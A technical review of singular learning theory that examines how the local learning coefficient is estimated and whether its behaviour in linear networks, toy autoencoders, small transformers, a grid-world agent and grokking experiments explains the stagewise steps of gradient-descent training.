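The factor t in the last step comes from the volume formula. If the volume of weights with a loss less than ε above the minimum is proportional to ε^λ, the volume with a loss about ε above the minimum is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The walk weights this volume by e^(−tε), which makes the average rise in loss exactly λ/t. With 10,000 examples, t is 1,086. The average rise is 0.00046 for the loss w² and 0.00023 for w⁴, and multiplying by t gives their LLCs of 1/2 and 1/4.

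That calculation leaves out the pull, which keeps the walk from wandering off to a different solution. Its effect is easy to work out for a single direction in which the loss rises like hw²/2. The true LLC counts 1/2 for every such direction, whatever the curvature h, but the estimate counts

½ · th/(th + γ).

If th is 100 times γ, the estimate is 0.495, which is close enough. If th is a hundredth of γ, the estimate is 0.005. A strong pull therefore makes the estimate depend on curvature, even though the LLC is not supposed to.

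Saddles cause a worse problem because the loss falls in some directions. A direction with loss −hw²/2 adds a negative amount, −½ · th/(γ − th), to the estimate, and if th reaches γ, the walk diverges toward lower loss. Plateaus often lie near saddles, where the LLC itself is undefined, so the estimator is least reliable at some of the checkpoints that matter most for this question.

If the steps are too small or too few, the walk does not spread out and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, the walk becomes unstable and the estimate is too high or infinite. Lau and colleagues advise lengthening the walk until the recorded loss stops rising and discarding the steps before that point. Even a slow rise in the loss can mean the estimate is much too low.

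### Tests against known values

Watanabe proved in 2013 that an estimate of this kind approaches the true coefficient as n grows, but his proof assumes exact sampling, so the guarantee is lost when small batches are used. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the method on 545 linear networks of random width and depth, with up to 100 million weights. For each network they drew random weights, used the map those weights compute as the target, and sampled around them. The estimates closely followed the exact values from Aoyagi's formula, and remained accurate when ordinary training had to find the minimum first.

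To match the formula, the walk needed different settings for networks of different sizes. The largest networks needed steps 25 times smaller than the smallest networks did, and five times as many. Some walks still diverged. The comparison is also slightly inexact, because the formula gives the lowest coefficient among all weights that compute the target, while the walk explores the area around one randomly chosen set of weights. Furman and Lau expected the two coefficients to be close but were not certain.

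For deep non-linear networks, there were no exact values to compare the estimates with. In a small ReLU network, the batch method agreed almost perfectly with a slower method that uses all the data and corrects its own numerical errors. This agreement supports the sampling but does not show that either method finds the true LLC.

For larger networks, LLC estimates can therefore only be compared with each other. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 photographs with different settings, and compared the estimates without interpreting their absolute values. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs.

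### The steps of linear networks

Furman and Lau also tracked the estimate while training linear networks with small starting weights. The target had five inputs, five outputs and singular values of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The loss fell in steps as the rank rose, and the estimate rose at each drop in the loss.

To avoid the problem with saddles, they replaced the correct answers at each checkpoint with the network's own current outputs. The checkpoint then has zero loss, so it counts as a minimum. The estimate therefore describes how complex the current function is for this network to compute, not the shape of the training loss around the saddle.

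The exact coefficient need not have risen. Aoyagi's formula gives a coefficient of 12.5 for a linear network with five inputs, five outputs and more than ten neurons in every hidden layer, whatever its depth and whatever the rank of the map it computes, from 0 to 5. Any weights that compute one of these maps have an LLC of at least 12.5, and a typical rank-five solution has an LLC of exactly 12.5. In networks this wide, an overall rise in the estimate must come from the limits of the sampling.

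A likely explanation is that each walk had only 100 steps, so its noise would move a weight by only about 0.01 in total. Such a move hardly affects the output while the weights are near zero. In the two-weight network that computes abx, it changes the product ab by about 0.0004 if a = b = 0.03, and by about 0.1 if a = b = 7. The estimate can therefore rise just because the weights have grown. It still marks the steps correctly, but in a linear network the loss and the singular values already show them.

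### Polygons in a small autoencoder

The toy model of superposition, the network from the previous section that squeezes six numbers into two, provides a better test because some of its exact coefficients are known. It has 18 parameters, namely an arrow Wᵢ with two coordinates and a bias bᵢ for each number. If the non-zero number is number j, with a value x between 0 and 1, output i is

ReLU(x(Wᵢ · Wⱼ) + bᵢ),

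where Wᵢ · Wⱼ is large if the two arrows point the same way and negative if they point in roughly opposite directions.

In the pentagon solution, five arrows have length 1.17 and biases of −0.28. When one of the five numbers these arrows represent is 1, its own output is 1.09, its two neighbours' outputs are 0.14 instead of 0, and the rest are 0. The hexagon has longer arrows and more negative biases, which raise the neighbours' outputs to 0.25. The hexagon is still more accurate overall because the pentagon never reconstructs the sixth number, which accounts for 0.056 of the pentagon's loss of 0.069.

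*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) classifies 18 families of critical points of this kind. The table lists the two polygons and three others that matter for training. The losses of the squares follow from the paper's formula.

| Critical point | How it treats the six numbers | Loss | Exact LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete square | reconstructs three, guesses a constant for two, ignores one | 0.153 | not given |
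| Square with one guess | reconstructs four, guesses a constant for one, ignores one | 0.104 | not given |
| Pentagon | encodes five, ignores one | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon with one guess | encodes five, guesses a constant for one | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | encodes all six | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

After observing the posterior switch from a pentagon to a hexagon, Chen and colleagues trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples. They started close to a square so that the run would pass several critical points with high loss. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples drawn from the posterior given 100 examples.

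In both experiments, the loss had plateaus at the levels of the classified critical points. One observed route follows the first four rows of the table in order. The third step on this route adds a constant guess for the missing number and raises the exact LLC from 7 to 8.5 while the loss falls by a tenth. At the other steps, the evidence is the estimated LLC, which rose each time the loss dropped. Chen and colleagues describe the loss and LLC curves as "opposing staircases".

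In the middle step, from the square to the pentagon, the network gains a fifth arrow but loses the constant guess it had made before. The estimated LLC still rises, so it reflects the net effect of such changes rather than just the number of pieces the network has learned.

Training never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, the clearest switch in the posterior. The move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. The runs also started at or near known critical points rather than from small random weights, so they don't show that an ordinary run would follow the same route. Finally, the estimator gave negative values at the most degenerate points. Chen and colleagues relied on the order of the estimates there, which was still correct, rather than on their size.

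### Stages in two transformers

In a transformer, the critical points are unknown, so researchers can't match a plateau to a polygon or a rank. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the LLC curve to divide training into stages. The researchers smoothed the curve and placed a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was nearly zero. The boundaries are therefore plateaus of the estimated LLC, whether or not the loss is also flat there.

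They applied this method to two small transformers. The first was a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, trained on ordinary text. The second had about 50,000 parameters and solved regression problems. It received a series of inputs x with noisy outputs y, all generated by one random linear rule, and had to predict the next output. The rule changed from one series to the next, so the network had to infer it from the examples in each series, an ability called in-context learning.

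The researchers divided each run into five stages, then looked for changes in what the network did and how it worked. They found clear changes in the first four stages of each run.

| Stage | Training steps | Estimated LLC | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | rises | predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | rises | uses position and learns common phrases of three or four tokens |
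| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | falls | forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | rises | forms induction heads and begins in-context learning |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | rises | predicts zero, the best guess without looking at the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | rises | learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | falls | gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | falls | stays fragile on such inputs, and more internal weights shrink to zero |

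The early stages fit the claim that networks learn simple solutions first. At the end of LM1, the language model predicted the next token roughly according to how often it follows the current one in the text. It then learned longer phrases, and later formed induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The regression transformer also learned to give the best answer possible without the examples before it learned to use them.

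In LR3 and LR4, the estimated LLC fell while performance on typical sequences kept improving, which contradicts the simplest form of the claim. Hoogland and colleagues found that many weights in the last normalization layer, which rescales signals just before the output, went to zero during these stages. The output then depended on only a few internal dimensions, so changes to many other parameters no longer mattered. They think this explains part of the fall. They have no clear explanation for the fall in LM3, though interactions between heads may play a role.

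The free energy formula allows the LLC to fall as the loss drops, but it doesn't explain when this happens. If the formula's two leading terms determine the outcome, the posterior should put more weight on a solution with both a lower loss and a lower LLC from the start. The regression transformer reached such a solution only after 40,000 steps. Saddle-to-saddle theory doesn't predict the fall either, and Hoogland and colleagues say that a full explanation is an open problem.

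The estimates for the language model also used settings far from those in the theory. With a million examples, the standard value of t is about 72,000, but Hoogland and colleagues used about 22, because a larger t would have required smaller steps, longer walks and larger batches. At that value, an estimate of 20 would mean an average rise in the loss of 0.9, whereas the LLC is defined in the limit as the rise shrinks to zero. They also set γ to at least 100. By the formula for a single direction, a direction with curvature below about 5 then gets less than half its proper weight in the estimate.

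Several checks nevertheless suggest that these choices do not fully explain the stages. Runs with other random seeds had similar stages. In the regression transformer, batch size hardly affected the estimates, and direct measurements of curvature did not show the same clear boundaries. Using the same random noise at every checkpoint smoothed the curve without changing its overall shape. However, settings that worked at the end of training could fail earlier, so the researchers had to test them at several checkpoints. The measurements for the two-layer language model alone took around 200 hours on a data-centre GPU.

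### Can the LLC detect circuits?

Hoogland and van Wingerden presented these techniques in a 2023 post, *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, as a first generation of methods for detecting and understanding sudden changes in networks. The techniques are appealing because researchers don't need to know in advance what they are looking for. For example, the LLC might register any large change in structure, whereas a measure of induction heads can find only induction heads.

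In the language model, the estimated LLC rose, fell and rose again during the formation of a single circuit, meaning a group of components that carry out a task together. The heads of this induction circuit began to pass information to one another in LM2, the previous-token heads took shape in LM3, and the induction heads followed in LM4. The LLC curve alone does not reveal that a circuit was forming, or which heads belonged to it.

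The match between stages and circuits is also weaker evidence than it may appear. Hoogland and colleagues first fixed the boundaries and then searched for changes within each stage. Many things change early in training, so a search with enough measures is likely to find a change in any long interval. They found nothing significant in the last stage of each run. They describe the link as preliminary and have not shown that changes in the LLC cause changes in structure, or the reverse. They also expect only large changes to appear in the curve.

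The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a single number for the whole network, so a simplification in one part can hide growth in another. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured the LLC of individual components to follow how the heads of a two-layer language model became different from one another and specialized. This gives more detail, but identifying what a head does still requires looking at its attention patterns or its effect on the output. An LLC curve is most useful for choosing which checkpoints to examine in these ways.

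### From a general method to memorized tasks

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, drew the linear rules for the regression problem from a fixed list of M rules instead of generating a new one each time. A transformer can then solve the problem in two known ways, which allows a comparison between them.

It can use ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line to the examples while keeping the coefficients small. This works for any rule, including rules outside the list. Or it can memorize the list and average its rules, giving each one a weight of

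e^(−4 × its total squared error on the examples so far).

If one rule has a total error of 0.5 and another has 1.5, the first gets about 55 times the weight of the second. Memorizing gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, but it does worse than ridge regression on new rules. Its advantage on the training tasks shrinks as the list gets longer.

Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters, each on a list of 1 to 32,768 rules or on an unlimited supply of rules. After training, the networks with up to 128 rules behaved as if they had memorized the list, while those with 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. During training, the networks with 16 to 128 rules first became more like ridge regression and then less like it. Their loss on new rules fell and later rose, reaching its lowest point after about 2,600 steps for 16 rules and 14,700 steps for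 128.

Carroll and colleagues explain this detour by a trade-off between loss and LLC. Memorizing a short list is both more accurate and simpler than ridge regression, so the network should learn to memorize it directly. Memorizing a medium-sized list takes more complexity, so the network should learn ridge regression first and the more accurate memorizing solution later. For a very long list, memorizing adds a lot of complexity and lowers the loss only slightly, so the network may stay with ridge regression throughout training.

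The measured LLCs partly support this. Among networks that had memorized their lists, the estimate increased with list length and passed ridge regression's value at about the length where the detour began. But it stopped increasing above 32 rules, which the researchers had not expected. The networks trained on longer lists may not have fully memorized them.

These estimates all come from the ends of different runs. Carroll and colleagues did not track the LLC through a single run as the network left ridge regression, so they did not observe a rise at that point. Their results show that the solution reached later in training had the higher coefficient, assuming that a network passing through ridge regression resembles the ones that ended there.

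The explanation also predicts that networks should eventually memorize any finite list, yet those trained on long lists kept behaving like ridge regression. They may have lacked capacity or training time, or become less able to change. Gradient descent may instead follow a different rule from the Bayesian posterior here.

### An agent that learns in stages

In reinforcement learning, a network controls an agent and learns from rewards instead of correct answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the free energy formula to this setting by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the agent's own. The extension requires, roughly, that no sequence of moves can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds when moves have predictable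 results and the network can represent the best strategy.

They tested the theory on a mouse that looks for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese is often in the top-left corner and otherwise in a random cell, and the reward is smaller the longer the mouse takes. There are only 14,520 possible combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate the regret exactly instead of estimating it from sample games. A network with 15 convolutional layers controlled the mouse.

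In a typical run, the mouse first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. This eventually brought it to the corner, but it wasted moves by bumping into walls. In the next phase it headed for the corner without bumping into walls and went through the cheese on the way if it could. In the last phase it went straight to the cheese. The regret was nearly constant within each phase and dropped quickly between phases. The estimated LLC rose sharply when the regret dropped, and it was higher in later phases.

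The pattern from the small autoencoder also appears in a deep network whose training data change as its behaviour changes. However, the estimated LLC of the first phase was 28.4 with a spread of 5.7 over 25 random seeds, so small differences between single runs mean little.

As in the regression transformer, the estimated LLC did not keep rising. During the final phase it slowly fell in every run, while the mouse's behaviour and regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues conclude that the network was finding a different way to represent the same behaviour. This fall fits the free energy formula better than the fall in the regression transformer, because at constant regret a lower LLC means a lower free energy.

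## Does singular learning theory explain the steps of gradient descent?

The posterior and gradient descent both depend on the loss L, so its critical points can shape both. As the number of examples n grows, the posterior concentrates around degenerate minima, while a training run slows near any critical point, including saddles. In the toy model of superposition, the same polygons account for both the clusters of posterior samples and the plateaus in the training loss.

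*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* builds a hypothesis on this overlap. In a dynamical transition, a training run moves from the neighbourhood of one critical point to that of another. The transition has a Bayesian antecedent if, at some sample size, the posterior starts to favour the second neighbourhood over the first. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that the dynamical transitions in neural network training have such antecedents. If it is true, singular learning theory explains why complexity rises between plateaus, because the posterior can switch to a neighbourhood with lower loss only if the LLC there is higher, unless lower-order terms in the free energy interfere.

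### Transitions in the toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues find the critical sample size n for a transition by solving

n·ΔL + Δλ·ln n + Δc = 0,

where ΔL and Δλ are the changes in loss and LLC. Δc stands for the lower-order terms. They estimate it from the prior alone, as the change in half the squared length of the weight vector. From the pentagon to the hexagon, the three changes are −0.02055, 1.5 and 2.75, which gives n = 601. Without Δc the answer would be about 445, so the prior matters even here.

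| Transition | Critical sample size | Seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Square with one guess to pentagon | 380 | yes |
| Pentagon to hexagon | 601 | no |
| Pentagon to pentagon with one guess | about 1,600 | yes |

The two transitions seen in training happen in the same order as their critical sample sizes, which supports the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues found likely antecedents for all the transitions they saw, with two possible exceptions, both moves between squares in which several neurons never fire. The predicted switches come at very small sample sizes, where slight changes in the estimated LLC or the constant can make them disappear.

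The missing move from pentagon to hexagon does not contradict the hypothesis, which requires dynamical transitions to have Bayesian counterparts but not the reverse. Gradient descent, unlike the posterior, has to pass through the weights between the two regions, so it may not make the move if they lie far apart or a ridge of high loss separates them. But this also means the hypothesis cannot predict which Bayesian transitions a training run will make, or where it will stop.

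The pentagon's actual next step, to the version with one guess, has only a weak antecedent. According to the formula, that version overtakes the plain pentagon at about 1,600 examples, but at that sample size the hexagon already has almost 200 million times the posterior weight of either. This still counts as an antecedent because the hypothesis compares only the two regions involved, even though a Bayesian learner would almost never be in either.

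At 1,000 examples, the number used in training, the same formula gives the plain pentagon about 30 times the posterior probability of the version with a guess, and the hexagon about 1,700 times that of the plain pentagon. Training nevertheless moved from the plain pentagon to the version with a guess. Even allowing for uncertainty in the constants, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) was not simply moving towards the regions with higher posterior probability given its own dataset.

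### Sample size and training time

The free energy formula describes what happens as the sample size n grows, but n usually stays fixed during training. To connect the two, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, suppose that the solutions SGD favours at step t are those the posterior favours at some sample size n, which grows with t. They acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the weights with the highest posterior probability.

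Their main example comes from Carroll and colleagues, whose transformers first approached ridge regression and later memorized their training tasks. A posterior would favor these solutions in the same order as n grows, if ridge regression has the lower LLC and memorizing has the lower loss. But the example gives no way to convert training steps into a number of examples, so the proposal predicts the order of the solutions but not when each appears.

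The proposal could still hold for a fixed dataset. Researchers often multiply n by a factor β in the posterior, making it proportional to φ(w)e^(−nβL(w)), where φ is the prior. Hoogland and colleagues note that β = 2 amounts to updating twice on every example. Since n and β affect the posterior only through their product, training could imitate a growing dataset if it somehow raised β. When SGD behaves like a sampler, weaker noise raises β, and a falling learning rate weakens the noise. But steps also appear at a constant learning rate, and in gradient flow, which has no noise.

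Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, do not equate n with time. They use the theory to ask which of several solutions to a fixed dataset is statistically favoured, and treat when SGD moves between them as a separate question about optimization. This approach is easier to defend, but it does not explain when the steps occur.

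### Plateaus at saddles

A more basic problem is that the plateaus of linear networks lie near saddles, where the LLC is undefined. In the two-weight network with loss (1 − ab)²/2, the origin is a saddle. The loss is lower than at the origin in half of any small disc around it, where a and b have the same sign. The volume of weights with a loss less than ε above the saddle's is therefore at least half the disc, however small the tolerance ε. Because this volume does not shrink to zero as ε does, it has no rate of shrinkage for the LLC to measure.

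The free energy formula fails for the same reason. Chen and colleagues require the point of lowest loss in each region to be in the region's interior, but in a region around a saddle, it is on the boundary.

One possible fix is to restrict the network to k modes, which makes the best rank-k map a minimum with a well-defined LLC. But the weights that satisfy this restriction exactly have no volume in the full parameter space, so their posterior probability is zero. To give them some volume, we have to let the unused weights vary a little, say up to 0.1. In the two-weight example, the loss at the edge of this region, a = b = 0.1, is about 0.01 lower than at the saddle. With 10,000 examples, the likelihood there is about 10⁴³ times as high, so the region's posterior weight concentrates near the edge where training leaves the region.

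To prevent this, the allowed size of the unused weights would have to shrink at least as fast as 1/√n. The region would then change with the sample size, whereas the standard formula compares fixed regions. In this example, a training run lingers at a saddle because the gradient is small, while the posterior stays near a saddle only as long as there are too few examples to show that nearby weights are better.

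Another repair is the "local Bayesian model" that Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) describe in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. Each checkpoint has its own model, with a normal prior centred on the checkpoint's weights. The prior pulls towards those weights, as in LLC estimation, and gives a proper posterior at any point in training. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training when this pull was strong enough.

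A stable estimate can still depend on the strength of the pull. At the saddle of the two-weight network, with the loss multiplied by 100, the estimate is about −0.33 for a pull of strength 200 and −0.01 for one of strength 1,000, and neither value is an LLC. Each checkpoint's local model also has its own prior, so the models do not compete for weight in a single posterior. They can help detect a change in the network, but a Bayesian transition requires competition between regions under the same prior.

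Furman and Lau replace the correct answers with the network's own outputs, but this does not fix the theory either, because it leaves out the direction in which the real loss falls.

### Larger modes first

Linear networks allow a direct comparison of the two accounts. Suppose the inputs are whitened and the answers contain noise with variance one. Leaving out a mode of strength s raises the loss by s²/2, so with n examples, including it lowers the error term of the free energy by ns²/2. With an ordinary prior, including the mode also raises the complexity term, but by an amount that grows no faster than ln n. The posterior therefore includes stronger modes at smaller sample sizes, just as gradient descent learns them earlier.

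The steps are spaced differently in training than in the posterior. A mode half as strong takes about twice as long to appear in training, but about four times as many examples are needed before the posterior includes it, ignoring logarithmic factors.

If the inputs are not whitened, even the order can differ. In training, the wait depends on the correlation s between input and output along the mode. The reduction in loss is s²/(2v), where v is the variance of the inputs. Compare two modes:

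| | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation s | 2 | 1 |
| Input variance v | 4 | 0.25 |
| Reduction in loss | 0.5 | 2 |
| Half learned in training, from 10⁻⁶ | time 3.3 | time 7.6 |

Training learns A first, but the posterior with an ordinary prior favours B first, because B lowers the loss four times as much. Solutions with only A or only B both have rank one, and their LLCs are equal, so A alone never dominates the posterior once there are more than a few examples. The hypothesis still holds in its weak, pairwise sense, because A alone overtakes the zero map at some sample size. But as with the pentagon and its guess, training passes through a plateau that has no matching stage in the posterior.

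### The scale of the starting weights

The starting weights control how long the plateaus last, but nothing in the two leading terms of the free energy corresponds to them. The prior is the natural candidate to represent them, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare it with the usual random initialization. A two-layer linear network shows how well that comparison holds.

Let the prior be normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ for every weight. For one mode with whitened inputs, the negative logarithm of the posterior density, at the best pair of weights with product w, is

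n(s − w)²/2 + w/σ²,

apart from a constant. The second term comes from the prior, because the smallest value of a² + b² for a given product w is 2w. The minimum stays at w = 0 until n reaches 1/(σ²s). After that, it lies at w = s − 1/(nσ²). When σ is very small, nearly all the posterior weight lies close to this minimum.

This gives the following comparison for the target with singular values 4, 2 and 1. The training columns show when each mode is half learned, and the posterior columns show the sample size at which it first appears.

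| Mode | Training from weights of 0.001 | Training from weights of 0.000001 | Posterior, σ = 0.001 | Posterior, σ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 4 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 250,000 | 250 billion |
| s = 2 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 500,000 | 500 billion |
| s = 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The narrow prior gives the right order and nearly the right proportions, since halving s now doubles the required sample size. It also corrects the order of modes A and B, because the point at which a mode appears depends on s and not on the variance of the inputs.

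But the predicted dependence on scale is far too strong. Making the starting weights a thousand times smaller roughly doubles the waiting times, while making the prior a thousand times narrower multiplies the sample sizes by a million. Converting sample sizes into training times would therefore require a different rule for every starting scale.

The narrow prior also removes the steps. A mode that appears in the posterior at sample size n₀ reaches half its strength at 2n₀ and 90% at 10n₀. The mode with s = 2 therefore begins to grow when the strongest mode is only half learned, and the weakest begins when the strongest is at 75%. Gradient flow, by contrast, completes most of each rise before the next one starts. Its plateaus come from exponential growth over a long time, which has no equivalent in the posterior.

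### Noise in stochastic gradient descent

Some arguments for a Bayesian view of training rely on noise. Under strong assumptions, a noisy form of gradient descent eventually visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability. If this kind of sampling caused the steps, the steps should depend on the noise.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, examined its role. They modelled SGD as gradient flow plus random noise whose size and direction depend on the current weights. If the weights are balanced and aligned with the target, each mode again follows an equation of its own. For two layers and noise-free answers, the variance of the noise in a mode is proportional to

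(η/B) · w²(s − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. It is zero when the mode is absent and when it is fully learned, with a maximum at half strength. For s = 1 and w = 10⁻⁶, it is about 60 billion times smaller than at its maximum. Noise is therefore weakest on the plateau, where a sampler would need it to leave the saddle.

In simulations with a six-layer linear network, both gradient descent and SGD learned five modes from largest to smallest, with plateaus between them, though SGD took longer. The pattern held qualitatively when the weights were neither balanced nor aligned at the start. Corlouer and colleagues conclude that noise mainly changes the timing. The noise along a mode also indicates progress, because it peaks shortly before the network has fully learned that mode.

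The end of training also looks different from a Bayesian posterior. With noise-free answers, SGD settled exactly on the target's strongest singular value. With noisy answers, it fluctuated around that value with a variance roughly proportional to η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size, whereas a posterior's width depends on the number of examples.

These results concern online training, where every batch is new, and the exact equations hold only for whitened inputs. Within that setting, they weaken the idea that sampling produces the steps, but they do not refute the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, because two processes can visit related critical points for different reasons.

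Other work finds that SGD noise does affect which solution a network reaches. Pesme and colleagues showed in 2021 that it favours sparser solutions in diagonal linear networks. Wang and Jacot's one-way jumps are another example, but they lower the rank, whereas the steps raise it.

### Random motion along a set of minima

When many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, noise can move a network among them without changing the loss. Larsson (2026) studies this motion in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*. Langevin dynamics is gradient flow with random noise of equal strength in every direction. Larsson starts the process on the set of weights with zero loss and makes the gradient term much stronger than the noise, so that the weights can move only along that set.

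The loss x⁴y² shows what happens. It is zero on both axes. Near a typical point of the x-axis it grows like y², so the LLC is 1/2. Near a typical point of the y-axis it grows like x⁴, so the LLC is 1/4. A run that starts on the x-axis sits in a valley whose width is proportional to 1/x². The valley widens towards the origin, where random motion has more room. After averaging over the fast motion across the valley, the position follows, approximately,

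dx = −(2/x) dt + noise.

The average pull towards the origin is 2 at x = 1 and 200 at x = 0.01. The run reaches the y-axis, where the LLC is lower, and stays there. For the loss x²y², both axes have an LLC of 1/2, and the run ends at the origin, where the multiplicity is higher.

Larsson derives candidate equations of this kind for any analytic loss that is never negative. They describe a training run that keeps moving to regions of lower LLC until it can go no lower without leaving the set of zero loss. The theory thus connects the LLC to changes during training on a fixed dataset, which the free energy formula does not do.

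Larsson's account does not explain the steps. It applies to sets of minima, but the steps lead past saddles. It also predicts that complexity falls while the loss stays constant, whereas complexity rises between plateaus. Larsson leaves open whether the noisy process converges to the candidate equations, and how motion on one part of the set connects to motion on the next.

The assumption about noise is a further obstacle. In the linear networks of Corlouer and colleagues, SGD noise vanishes when the network fits noise-free answers exactly, so SGD, unlike Langevin dynamics, has no noise to push it along the set of perfect fits. Larsson's mechanism may still apply to SGD if the answers are noisy, but his proof does not cover noise whose strength varies with direction.

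### Falling complexity and grokking

The free energy formula favours a fall in complexity when the loss stays the same, as in the last phase of training for the mouse-and-cheese agents. The free energies of two regions with the same loss differ by Δλ·ln n. With n = 1,000 examples and an LLC gap of Δλ = 5, the difference is 34.5, which gives odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1 in favour of the simpler region.

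Cullen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to grokking. In their view, a network first reaches a memorizing solution with a high LLC and later moves to a generalizing solution with a low one, while the training loss stays near zero. They trained a two-layer network with 1,024 squaring neurons on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then declined. During the decline, accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply while training accuracy hardly changed. The estimate used only training data, yet it closely followed the loss on unseen data.

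A measure of total curvature moved with the LLC until the network generalized, then increased while the LLC continued to fall. The network was becoming more degenerate in some directions and more sharply curved in others, so measuring curvature alone would have missed the simplification shown by the falling LLC.

The exact formulas in the same paper give the explanation less support. For addition modulo p with K hidden neurons, the memorizing solution has an LLC of at most pK/2, and the generalizing solution has a generic value of K(3p − 1)/2. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, these are 27,136 and 80,896, whereas the explanation requires the generalizing solution to have the lower LLC. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the memorizing formula assumes a frozen hidden layer and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues note that the generalizing value is lower if the solution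 uses fewer distinct neurons. It would have to use fewer than about 344 of the 1,024 to fall below the memorizing bound. In their experiments, the final LLC grew in proportion to the width, which they take as a sign that the extra neurons were not simply redundant.

Even if the generalizing solution has the lower LLC, the formula does not explain the delay. At equal loss, the formula's two leading terms favour the simpler solution at every sample size, so there is no reason to expect a Bayesian learner to memorize first. Gradient descent may reach the memorizing solution first because that solution is close to the starting weights or because the output layer learns quickly. The posterior accounts for neither possibility, because it does not describe the path that training takes.

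Weight decay is a competing explanation for the later fall in complexity, because a penalty on large weights can pull a network towards a simpler solution even without noise to make volume matter. In Larsson's equations, weight decay likewise adds a pull separate from the one towards a lower LLC. Cullen and colleagues used weight decay in the run described above, and in DeMoss and colleagues' experiments, networks typically stayed complex without some form of regularization.

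The regression transformers of Hoogland and colleagues are even harder to explain, because their estimated LLC fell while the loss was also improving. Such a change can have a Bayesian antecedent only if the lower-order terms favour the earlier solution. For instance, if those terms gave the earlier solution a free-energy advantage of 10, and the later solution had a loss 0.01 lower and an LLC 2 lower, the posterior would switch to the later solution at about 90 examples. An antecedent at so small a sample size would explain little about a change that came after tens of thousands of training steps. Explaining that timing would require knowing the rate at which gradient descent moves from one solution to the other, which the free energy of the two solutions does not determine.
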